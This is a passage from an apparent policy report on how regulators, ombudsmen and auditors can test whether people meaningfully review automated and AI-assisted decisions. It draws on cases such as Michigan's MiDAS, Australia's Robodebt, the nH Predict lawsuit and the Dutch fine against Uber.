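A second trial, in four Utah counties, is closer to the work of a benefits office because judges decided from paper files without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases. Judges required cash bail against the tool's recommendation to release in 52.7 per cent of all cases when they did not see its output, and in 46.1 per cent when they did. The output made judges more lenient, but they still rejected most of its recommendations to release.

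Random withholding can understate the AI's influence. A judge who sees the scores every other day may learn what the tool scores as risky and apply the same criteria when the scores are withheld. Withholding can also take a lot of staff time where the AI has replaced most of the reading. If the benefits office withheld the output in 20 cases a day, officials would need 500 minutes to decide them, a tenth of their capacity.

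### When lawful deciders disagree

Testers can measure a catch rate only when they know that the seeded error is an error, and they can use a reference panel only when the panel can recognise a right answer. In Castell's case, a summary that leaves out the number of good days is plainly defective, but there may be no single right answer on whether her sister gives "help". If a tester seeded a "wrong" answer to that question, the test would measure whether reviewers agree with the tester.

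Such disagreement can be large, as the studies of asylum judges showed. In *Does peer review work?*, Ho studied the problem among food safety inspectors in Washington State, using randomised peer inspections and weekly meetings. A benefits office could likewise have two officials decide the same file separately and discuss the cases where they disagree.

The rate at which officials agree with each other is a useful benchmark even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose two officials who haven't seen the AI's output reach the same result in 83 per cent of files, and each agrees with the AI in 81 per cent. The AI then differs from officials about as often as they differ from each other. But if reviewers who have seen the output agree with it in 97 per cent of files, they agree with the AI far more often than they would with an independent colleague. The benchmark can't reveal an error that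 the officials and the AI all make, such as misreading the rule in the same way.

A panel makes mistakes too. If each of three members is right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. A reviewer with perfect judgement would appear to be wrong in about a tenth of cases when compared with that panel. Officials with the same training are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so a real panel may do worse. The inspector should therefore report how often the panel was unanimous, and should not count a reviewer's decision as an error merely because two of the three members disagreed with it.

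Later events don't always show whether a decision was right either. Bail decisions have measurable consequences, but Imai and colleagues point out that a score which predicts only what happens after release can't be used to tell whether bail would help. Some people would be rearrested whatever the judge decided, and others would be rearrested only if she imposed cash bail. Benefits decisions leave even less to check. If the office stops Castell's allowance and she manages without it, perhaps because her sister gave up work, that doesn't show that she was ineligible.

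Quality checks often measure something narrower than whether a decision was right. *The UK Home Office Asylum Machine Is Moving Faster*, a strongly opinionated blog post by therandomarchivist, summarises a report by the British borders inspectorate. According to the post, a Home Office team judged 37 of 47 sampled decisions to grant asylum "likely to be incorrect" because they contained too little evidence. A badly documented grant may still be right, and a sample made up only of grants can't reveal a wrongful refusal. The post also says inspectors found that 54 per cent of asylum decisions met the department's quality standard, while the department's own figure was 62 per cent, and the two could not be reconciled.

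### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals shows what can happen when an agency chooses the wrong standard. The Board decides veterans' appeals about disability compensation and other benefits. For nearly 15 years, it ran a review programme, which used no AI, in which a team of full-time attorneys checked a random 5 to 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

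The random selection also created an experiment. If the review corrected errors that mattered, courts should have overturned a smaller share of the selected decisions than of the others. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues) compared the two groups using records of nearly 600,000 cases and found that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals.

The Board reported that 94 per cent of its decisions were accurate. David Ames, who co-wrote the study and had once led the office that did the reviews, called the figure "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems", according to Medical Xpress (2019). Ho and Marcus write in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the programme gave the Board no incentive to improve.

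The Board had random samples, qualified reviewers and the power to correct mistakes before they did harm, all of which an inspector might want from a benefits office. But it also decided what counted as an error. An agency that scores itself by its own standard can improve its score by counting fewer things as errors. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later found that the Board was still checking a monthly random sample for errors it had defined itself. The GAO also found that the Board was monitoring court outcomes but had not fully assessed what caused its common errors.

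*Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion study of three US agencies, found that the agencies were deeply unclear about what they wanted quality assurance to achieve. A programme meant to produce a reassuring figure for Congress needs a stable definition of error, while one meant to help judges improve should look for the mistakes they currently miss. A regulator that tests human reviewers of AI should set the error criteria itself, or at least have someone outside the office being tested approve them before the test begins.

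### Staff who spot the tests

Reviewers may recognise a seeded file because the claimant has no payment history or because every test contains the same kind of error. If they then read it with unusual care, the catch rate will be too high. Files adapted from real closed cases are harder to spot than invented ones. If the office's logs show that reviewers spend 20 minutes on test files and four on everything else, they have probably noticed the difference. The inspector can also ask reviewers afterwards to pick out the tests from a list of recent files. If they can't do better than guessing, the catch rate is more credible.

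Staff may see secret tests as a trap, so the office should tell them that it uses seeded cases, without saying which files they are, and agree in advance not to use individual results for discipline. Airports, by contrast, use projection results to monitor individual screeners, who see many more test images than a benefits official would. Staff who know about the tests may become more careful with all their files. This would benefit claimants, but the measured catch rate would then apply only while testing continued.

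The tests also affect claimants. Reviewing seeded files takes time away from real ones, and a closed case may contain health information that the office needs a lawful reason to reuse. If sampling or re-decision shows that Castell wrongly lost her allowance, the office has to reopen her case as well as record the error. Random withholding means some people get a decision made without the AI, which may be slower. This is easier to defend while nobody knows whether the AI improves decisions than after the evidence clearly favours one arrangement.

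Testing also needs expertise that a small office may not have. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) write in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that checklists take few resources but may certify oversight that doesn't work, while experiments need people trained in research methods. They suggest using an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer, but leave open how often an office should repeat a test, for instance after an update to the AI or a change of staff. A seeded test of 30 files would be small enough to repeat after every major update.

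### Who has run these tests

There is no public record of a regulator using seeded cases, blind re-decisions or random withholding to test the people who review AI outputs in benefits, asylum or similar decisions. Nor does any regulator appear to have published an error rate from its own random sample of AI outputs in those fields. The nearest examples come from elsewhere:

| Test | Nearest known use | Who ran it |
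|---|---|---|
| Sampling AI outputs | Asylum summaries in the UK | The Home Office, on its own tool |
| Seeded cases | Weapons in airport X-ray images | Airports, under security rules |
| Blind re-decision | None found for reviewers of AI in a live office | – |
| Random withholding | Bail decisions in Wisconsin and Utah | University researchers, with the courts' cooperation |

The UK's data protection authority, the ICO, has come closest to recommending a seeded test. In *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, the ICO expects organisations to document how they sample AI decisions, the sample size and how much error they will tolerate. It lists "mystery shopping exercises", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information, among the "options to consider", so an organisation can follow the guidance without running one. The ICO doesn't say how many test files to use or what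 catch rate is good enough.

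## What appeals and reopened files reveal

Even a benefits office that has never tested its reviewers knows how often claimants win on appeal. But because the people who appeal may be unlike those who don't, the office can't safely conclude that its officials are approving bad decisions if most appeals succeed, or that the decisions are sound if hardly anyone appeals.

### What 160 reversals can establish

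Suppose the office refuses 10,000 claims in a year. Of these claimants, 200 appeal, and the tribunal reverses 160 of the refusals, a reversal rate of 80 per cent. Assume that the tribunal is always right, so that every reversal corrects an error and every refusal it upholds was sound. Nobody has examined the other 9,800 refusals. If all of them were right, the share of wrong refusals is:

160 ÷ 10,000 = 1.6%

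If all of them were wrong, it is:

(160 + 9,800) ÷ 10,000 = 99.6%

The appeal figures are consistent with both extremes and any error rate between them. Claimants with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true error rate. But the people the office treats worst may be too ill to fill in the form, in which case the figures would leave out many of its mistakes. More appeals would narrow the range only slowly. With 2,000 appeals and 1,600 reversals, the true error rate could still be anywhere from 16 to 96 per cent.

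Tribunals also reverse decisions for reasons unrelated to the official's review. A claimant who brings a new medical report may win even though the official decided correctly on the evidence available at the time. Tribunals could record whether they reversed a decision because of new evidence, evidence the official overlooked, a mistake about the rule or a different judgement on the same facts. Of these reasons, overlooked evidence is the best sign that the official didn't read the file.

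### Reopening cases that nobody appealed

An inspector can narrow the range by drawing a random sample from the 9,800 refusals nobody appealed and having qualified officials decide those cases again. Suppose they reopen 400 and find 40 wrong refusals, or 10 per cent. That suggests about 980 errors among the 9,800. Adding the 160 reversals gives 1,140, or 11.4 per cent of all refusals, with a sampling range of about 9 to 15 per cent. At 25 minutes a file, the work would take the office's 12 reviewers two days.

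American health insurance allows a comparison between appealed denials and a random sample of denials. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage, a version of Medicare, the public programme that mainly covers older people. When patients or providers appealed denials in 2014–2016, the insurers reversed about 75 per cent of them. The US health department's Office of Inspector General later drew a random sample of denials from one week in June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. Its report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), estimates that 13.3 per cent of refusals to authorise care in advance were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.9 to 19.3 per cent.

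The two figures cover different years, and the first includes refusals to pay for care already given. Even so, using the reversal rate as an error rate would probably have overestimated the errors several times over. Within three months, the insurers had reversed their decisions on only about a fifth of the refused requests in the sample that met the rules, mostly after appeals.

The inspectorate's figure of 13.3 per cent is somewhat debatable. Many of these refusals rested on the insurers' own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a scan, and the guidance was too vague to settle whether insurers could apply them.

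### Michigan reopens its fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency reopened all its unappealed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, so its results have no sampling error. During that period, the agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and impose penalties. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) explains that the software followed logic trees. A claimant who didn't return a questionnaire, or who chose certain multiple-choice answers, received a fraud finding. The state collected some of the penalties by seizing tax refunds and deducting money from wages.

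The final count is in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reopened | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

None of these claimants had appealed. Appeals had resolved another 4,955 cases, about 7 per cent of the total. An official who took not appealing as a sign of guilt would have been wrong in 70 per cent of the remaining cases.

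People often quote a higher error rate of 93 per cent. That rate is based on the first 22,427 cases the state reviewed, and the state cleared 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The 85 per cent figure comes from the completed review and is the better one for findings by computer alone.

The 44 per cent is unusually direct evidence of nominal oversight, because a person had been involved in every one of those findings and the agency still withdrew nearly half. But the fall from 85 to 44 per cent doesn't measure how much the investigators helped, because the cases that reached them may have been different. The figures also don't show what share of the computer's errors the investigators caught, because they include only people who ended up with a fraud penalty. The figures would be the same whether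 investigators had cleared nobody or had cleared another 10,000 innocent people, which would mean catching about half of the computer's errors.

Many of the investigators' mistakes came from the agency's method. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on cases with staff involvement, the agency attributed 72 per cent of reversals to its practice of averaging wages over a quarter. Suppose a woman earns 6,500 dollars in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging assigns her 500 dollars in wages every week, so she appears to have worked while claiming. An investigator who checked the arithmetic would have found it correct. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the method.

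Staff may also have had little room to disagree. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020) notes that the agency's logic trees required a finding of fraud whenever a claimant failed to answer the questionnaire, even if the computer hadn't handled the whole case. Even a conscientious investigator who followed that rule could penalise someone who had never seen the questions.

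The reversals don't mean all these claimants were entitled to the money. The agency said most had received benefits they were not due but had not intended to commit fraud. It was also reviewing its own work under political pressure, which may have made it more generous than an independent panel. It stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015, and by August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

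### Why tribunal losses did not stop Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a similar average. It spread people's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's fortnights and looked for mismatches with what they had reported. Before the scheme, staff usually investigated a mismatch, for example by asking the employer for pay records. This was the check most likely to reveal that someone had earned all her money in six months and claimed benefits in the other six. Robodebt largely removed it and left recipients to prove what they had earned, sometimes years earlier.

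Appeals could reach only a small part of the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) says the government planned to apply the process to some 866,857 instances of possible overpayment. The tribunal that heard the appeals made about 13,000 decisions a year. Even if all its decisions over four years had concerned Robodebt, they would have covered only 6 per cent of those instances. People who assumed that the government's arithmetic was right had no reason to appeal.

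Some recipients did appeal and win. Shorten, a minister, told Parliament in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that from 2016 the tribunal made a series of decisions questioning the legal basis for averaging. Each win cancelled or changed one person's debt but didn't bind the department in other cases. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" and went on averaging. The department also didn't take its losses to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public, so other recipients and their lawyers had little chance to learn that the method had failed.

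The manager of the department's appeals branch had not read a key 2017 ruling that the debts were legally unenforceable. She told the commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions a year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 decisions per person. The branch had other work, but a few lawyers could have grouped the cases the department lost by reason and read one ruling from each group.

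A few lost cases can reveal many other errors when the errors share a cause. The range from 1.6 to 99.6 per cent comes from treating each refusal as a separate question, but a ruling that averaging can't prove a debt casts doubt on every debt calculated that way. The department could have discovered the problem from such a ruling, without a high appeal rate or a random sample. It needed someone with the duty to ask how many other people the ruling affected and the authority to stop the notices.

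The Robodebt royal commission recommended that departments identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal issues, and that the tribunal publish more of its social security decisions. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions. In its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations fully or in principle.

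### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Appeal figures have become part of a US lawsuit over whether doctors or software refused care. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built the software, nH Predict, which compares a patient with a database of about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

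The complaint against UnitedHealth, filed in November 2023, alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed their denials, and that those who did won about 90 per cent of the time. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an account of the case in the critical newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, points out that the widely quoted "90% error rate" comes from these appealed denials. Even if both allegations are true, 100,000 denials would produce 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent.

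UnitedHealth says the claim that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions is a "faulty premise". The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves that dispute for later. The surviving claims, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make those decisions.

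The evidence may therefore show how those people worked. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, how it evaluated and disciplined the relevant staff, and what its internal AI Review Board did. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the source code or the data. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

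No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of a wider class of patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*).

Federal inspectors have since published firmer figures on a related decision, whether to approve admission to a skilled nursing facility. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18 per cent of denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those. On the same assumptions as before, at least 17 per cent of all denials were wrong, a far more informative minimum than the lawsuit's 0.18 per cent. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the appealed denials that naviHealth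 had issued. The inspectors' summary doesn't mention nH Predict, and Lokken's case concerned the end of a stay, so these figures can't settle the lawsuit.

UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 per cent of its appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Its first reviewers may have been wrong in almost every case that patients contested, or its appeals staff may approve almost anything to avoid a dispute. Either way, the initial refusal mainly delayed care for patients who appealed and may have denied it to those who didn't.

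### Complaints against online platforms

Under Article 20(6) of the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must decide users' complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means. The rule covers complaints about removed posts and suspended accounts, among other things. It doesn't prevent software from making the first decision, and the "supervision" requirement could be met by a person who oversees many complaints without studying each one.

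Users can also take a dispute to a certified out-of-court body. These bodies can't impose a binding settlement, but they must report each year how many disputes they received and how they ended. Users don't have to complain to the platform first, so the bodies' reversal rates would be a useful outside check on platforms' complaint handling if they separated disputes in which the platform had already reviewed a complaint from those in which it hadn't. Suppose a body finds for the user in 60 of 100 disputes. If the platform had already reviewed a complaint in only 40 of the 100, and the body reversed 20 of those, only those 20 reversals are evidence about the complaint review that Article 20(6) regulates.

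The body should also count separately any case the user wins because the platform sent no evidence, since the platform's reviewer may have been right. Even with these distinctions, the disputes come from users who chose to pursue them, so the reversal rate has the same wide limits as the benefits office's.

### What people need to be told

Appeals can work as a check only if the people affected know that a decision has been made and can see what might be wrong with it. The federal court in Michigan found that each plaintiff had sufficiently shown that the agency gave inadequate notice of the fraud finding and its efforts to collect the money. In Australia, after the Royal Commission had reported, debt letters still contained little about why or how a debt arose, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent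 reform*.

A letter telling Irene Castell that she "does not meet the criteria" gives her nothing to correct. A useful letter would include:

- the finding that decided the case, such as "you need help on two days a week", and the rule that requires four;
- the evidence for that finding, with the interview transcript and the AI's summary attached;
- which parts of the work the AI system did, and what the official checked;
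- how to appeal, by what date, and where to get free help;
- whether her allowance continues while she waits, and whether she may have to repay it if she loses.

Castell knows she told the interviewer five days, so she could spot the mistake from the first item alone. The summary would help her explain how it happened, and with it the tribunal would know to look for the same omission elsewhere. The Digital Services Act already requires platforms to tell users the facts behind many of these decisions, how any automation was used and how to seek redress.

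Someone whose award is too low needs the same information as someone whose claim fails, or she may not realise that the award is too low. The office also has to act on what successful appeals reveal. If a tribunal finds that the summary tool leaves out how often claimants need help, the office should search its closed files for the same fault and reopen those cases without waiting for appeals, because claimants who received the older, vaguer letter had no way of knowing that they should appeal.

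## Which bodies can audit oversight, and what they have done

If the benefits office ignores the lessons of the appeals it loses, an outside body has to find the fault and make the office change, but few bodies can do both. An ombudsman can question the officials who stopped Irene Castell's allowance but can't fine the office. A data protection authority can order the office to change its process but can't decide whether Castell needs help on four days a week.

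| Body | What it can examine | What it can impose | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | Records, systems and premises | Orders, bans on using personal data, and fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover | Doesn't decide who is entitled to what, and can't supervise courts' judicial work |
| EU market surveillance authority | Technical documents, data sets and, if necessary, source code | Corrections, removal of a system from the market, and fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover | The main duties start in December 2027 |
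| Ombudsman | Complaints, and the agency's files and staff | Recommendations | The government can decline them |
| Public auditor | Public bodies' records and spending | A report to parliament | Covers few systems in any year |
| Judicial council or court administration | The courts' own software and logs | Rules for courts and, in some countries, discipline of judges | Judges largely check other judges |
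| Regulator of lawyers | Law firms' files and procedures | Conditions, fines and loss of the right to practise | Doesn't cover agencies or platforms |
| Arbitration institution | The cases it administers | Its own rules, and often the choice of arbitrator | No public regulator checks its work |

The maximum fine for a large company is the higher of the two figures. Each EU country decides how far these fines apply to public authorities, so an order to change the process may be the strongest measure available against a benefits agency.

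### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber has since ended the violations and appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

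The case began in France in 2020, when a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the country's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. The CNIL helped with the checks, the analysis of the evidence and the draft decision, according to its *Automated decisions* (2026).

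The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations. A complete absence is easier to prove than nominal oversight. An investigator can take one suspended account and check whether any employee handled the case before the suspension took effect. If none did, the company can't argue about how carefully its staff worked. If an employee clicked "approve", the investigator has to show that the click added nothing. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed this difficulty in 2023 by expecting Uber to show what its staff had contributed.

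Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber denies ever automating a permanent deactivation, while the authority says a computer sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings. Detailed logs could settle the question. Uber also says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that drivers could contest them. That affects how much harm the suspensions did, but being able to contest a suspension afterwards doesn't mean that a person took part in the decision.

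Uber calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The fine works out to about €6.5 million for each of those drivers, but the count covers only one year and one reason, and it leaves out drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. The law firm Hunton notes that the authority also faulted Uber for telling drivers too little about the automation. The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025, so the amount reflects the size of the company as well as the harm.

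Sterling calls the fine the second-largest yet under the GDPR and says courts often reduce or reverse such fines after years of appeals. The money doesn't go to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

### How the UK regulator found rubber-stamping

The ICO questioned more than 30 employers about their automated recruitment tools between March 2025 and January 2026. They took part voluntarily, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. This review posed a harder problem because the employers could point to a manager who had rejected each candidate.

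Most of the employers said that their tools only supported decisions. The tools typically gave each candidate a suitability score, and managers had to review the scores and choose who went on to the next stage. *Meaningful human involvement* explains why the ICO didn't accept this account. Managers with many applications gave priority to the highest scores. The ICO often saw evidence that they were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates, and employers could not consistently show how they had reduced this risk.

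The ICO gives the example of a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores and can open every candidate's answers. In practice she focuses on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated decisions, although a person clicked to reject each candidate. Decisions about green candidates in the same round may have meaningful human involvement.

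With this method, an inspector only has to compare the employer's written procedure with the files the manager opened, and does not have to argue about what the manager was thinking. In a benefits office, the same comparison might show that officials read the file before approving an award but not before refusing one.

Inspectors would get a much more favourable picture if they only asked organisations whether they checked their AI's work. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government study in which 84 per cent of AI adopters said they checked automated outputs, 67 per cent reported significant checking, and 2 per cent reported no oversight. Those answers could be sincere, since an employer may believe that managers follow their training.

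The employers in the recruitment review volunteered, and they may differ from those who refused. The ICO doesn't say how many of them rubber-stamped rejections, how many candidates this affected, or whether any of those rejected should have gone through. It responded by setting expectations rather than issuing fines. Employers must either involve a person meaningfully in every decision about every candidate, or treat the decisions as automated and provide the legal safeguards.

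### Market surveillance and the limits at the courtroom door

From 2 December 2027, market surveillance authorities will enforce the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in benefits, asylum and employment. They will be able to demand a provider's technical documents and data sets, inspect premises without notice, and see source code if other checks aren't enough. They will also be able to order a provider to correct or withdraw a system.

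These powers suit faults in the product itself. If a summary tool regularly leaves out how often claimants need help, a data protection authority investigating one office might get the problem fixed only there. A market surveillance authority could require the provider to fix it for every office that uses the tool. Market surveillance authorities also have to check that deployers meet their own duties towards reviewers.

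Article 74(8) of the Act reserves supervision of AI systems used in asylum, law enforcement and justice for data protection authorities or bodies with comparable independence. It also bars market surveillance from affecting the independence of judicial authorities or interfering with their judicial work.

Article 55(3) of the GDPR similarly bars data protection authorities from supervising courts acting in their judicial capacity, a phrase the EU Court of Justice interprets broadly. In 2022 it held that a Dutch court was acting in its judicial capacity when it gave journalists temporary access to case documents. Using AI to summarise evidence is even more central to a judge's work. An authority could probably still test the commercial tool on invented files, but it couldn't ask the judge how long she spent reviewing the real evidence.

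The limit is sensible because governments often appear as parties in court, and a government body that could inspect a judge's working methods might use that power to pressure her. The GDPR's recitals suggest that bodies within the judicial system could supervise the courts' use of personal data instead.

### An ombudsman examines the aged care algorithm

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman can require federal officials to hand over documents and answer questions, but he can't force an agency to accept his conclusions. When he began examining the aged care assessments in April 2026, HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported criticism that he was investigating complaints about the tool rather than the tool itself.

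His report followed on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably. He criticised the missing override and the public information, which didn't adequately explain how assessors' answers produced the results. Orange City Life quotes his finding that the department had not understood "what legal framework it was meant to create".

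UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a Guardian article, reports that the inquiry also found the department did not enforce the quality-control terms in its contracts with assessment providers. The department also had not verified that all the assessors who supply the answers held the required clinical qualifications. The French outlet Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* adds that the department made too little use of complaints to detect faults.

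An inquiry can establish all this from legislation, contracts and correspondence. The Ombudsman did not have to test how carefully assessors review the algorithm's results, because the law gave their disagreement no effect. He did not test whether the results were clinically correct or estimate how many people received a wrong one, but he called for an independent evaluation.

The department defended its preparation by citing 22,000 live trials of the assessment questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Both sides can be right, because a question can work well in an interview even if the algorithm later gives the answer too little weight.

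On 6 October, shortly before the Ombudsman reported, the department published information about the funding algorithm. EconoTimes reports that the Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce the results. An auditor could find out by giving an independent team the published rules and a few hundred anonymised questionnaires, then comparing the team's funding levels with the ones people received. A match would show that the algorithm follows its rules, but not that the rules are fair.

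The department only "noted" the recommendation to let assessors replace a clinically inappropriate result. It pointed to a narrower route for reviewing exceptional cases, which the government expects to open in January 2027. The inquiry took about six months, compared with roughly six years from the French complaint to the Uber fine, but nothing it produced was binding on the department.

### Auditors, and the body Australia did not create

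The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended in 2023 that the government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to audit both the technical operation of automated decisions and their fairness. The government accepted the recommendation, but this committed it only to considering the idea.

In October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the health department had not complied with this recommendation or with another calling for plain-language explanations and public access to business rules and algorithms. One department could hardly have set up a national audit body alone, so the rest of the government shares responsibility for that failure. The aged care tool came into use more than two years after the commission reported, and there was still no such body to examine it first.

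The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) checks how federal agencies perform and spend public money. It has listed the aged care assessment system as a possible audit topic, which doesn't commit it to an audit. ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the tool as using a rules-based algorithm, which supports the minister's claim that it isn't AI.

The Netherlands Court of Audit showed in 2022 that a public auditor could do such work. It examined nine government algorithms using a framework that covered governance, data and models, privacy, computer security and ethics. Three met all the basic requirements. Problems with the other six included poor control over how an algorithm performed, possible bias, and risks of data leaks or unauthorised access.

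The Dutch audit compared very different systems against the same requirements, and it could examine algorithms that nobody had complained about. It predates the use of language models to write summaries and draft decisions. Auditors could extend the framework to reviewers, but they would have to add a measure of how many errors officials correct.

### Courts that check themselves

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees court administration and can discipline judges, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. The resolution prohibits court AI systems whose results people can't review, and requires regular audits of high-risk uses, such as evaluating evidence.

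A Brazilian judge who uses generative AI to help draft a ruling may decide whether to mention this in the ruling. The court's internal system must record the use automatically, for statistics, monitoring and possible audit. An auditor therefore has a list of AI-assisted rulings even when the parties don't know that AI was used. With that list, the Council could compare how often higher courts overturn AI-assisted rulings with how often they overturn other rulings of the same type, though the comparison would mislead if judges mostly used AI for easy cases.

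The resolution classifies tools that produce supporting text for judicial decisions as low-risk if a judge supervises the work and settles the final version. This is a weakness, because the lighter rules for low-risk tools assume that the judge really supervises the work, which is what an audit should establish.

Nine of the Council's 15 members are judges, and the others are prosecutors, lawyers and citizens, so outsiders have some part in the supervision without the government controlling it. The Council does not appear to have published figures on how often judges change AI-written drafts.

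### Conditions for an AI law firm, and none for arbitrators

Law firms need their regulator's permission before they take their first client, which gives legal regulators an advantage over most other bodies. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, an English firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims courts.

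Before giving approval, the regulator sought assurances about quality checks, confidentiality, conflicts of interest and invented information. The system may not propose case law, and it takes a step only after the client approves. Named solicitors remain accountable for its work. Co-founder Philip Young planned to check every output at first and only a sample later.

The ban on proposing case law prevents invented precedents without relying on anyone to notice them. Client approval is a weaker safeguard. A plumber owed £2,000 knows whether the customer paid but may not know whether a letter meets the court's rules, so Young's checks have to cover the law. Before he reduces them, the regulator could ask for the error rate in the letters he has already checked, and for a test of whether the remaining reviewers catch such errors. Garfield acts for one side and doesn't decide the dispute, so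 a judge or the opposing party may also find its mistakes.

No public regulator audits private arbitrations in this way. If an arbitrator signs an AI-drafted award without reading the evidence, the losing party can ask a court to set the award aside, but needs some sign of what happened, such as the false citations in Quebec. The institution that administers the case could keep logs and test its arbitrators. Its commercial interest in its reputation gives it a reason to do so, but also a reason not to publish a bad result.

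The AI Act will close part of this gap in the EU, because it covers some systems that help arbitrators apply the law. It will let authorities check those systems, but not review awards. Legislators could also require arbitration institutions to disclose more. California already makes private arbitration companies publish information about their consumer cases, including outcomes, and could require them to report whether AI drafted the award and whether the arbitrator changed the proposed result.

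### An audit from start to finish

An auditor of the benefits office should start with cheap checks that can settle the matter early. The costs below are rough estimates for an office with 12 reviewers, where a full review takes 25 minutes.

| Stage | Cost | Legal power needed | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map the decisions | A few days | To demand information | Data protection authorities, ombudsmen and public auditors |
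| Demand the logs | Several days of technical work | To obtain records and stop their deletion | The same bodies, within their remits |
| Screen for impossible review | About a day | None beyond access to the logs | Anyone who has the logs |
| Interview and observe reviewers | 24 hours, at two hours each | To enter premises and question staff | Many data protection authorities and ombudsmen |
| Run seeded and blind tests | Up to 13,850 minutes of staff time | To use real files and place test files in the queue | The office itself. Outside bodies mostly need its cooperation |
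| Reopen 400 unappealed refusals | 10,000 minutes | To read the files and, for any correction, to change the result | Auditors can often read them, but usually only the office can change them |
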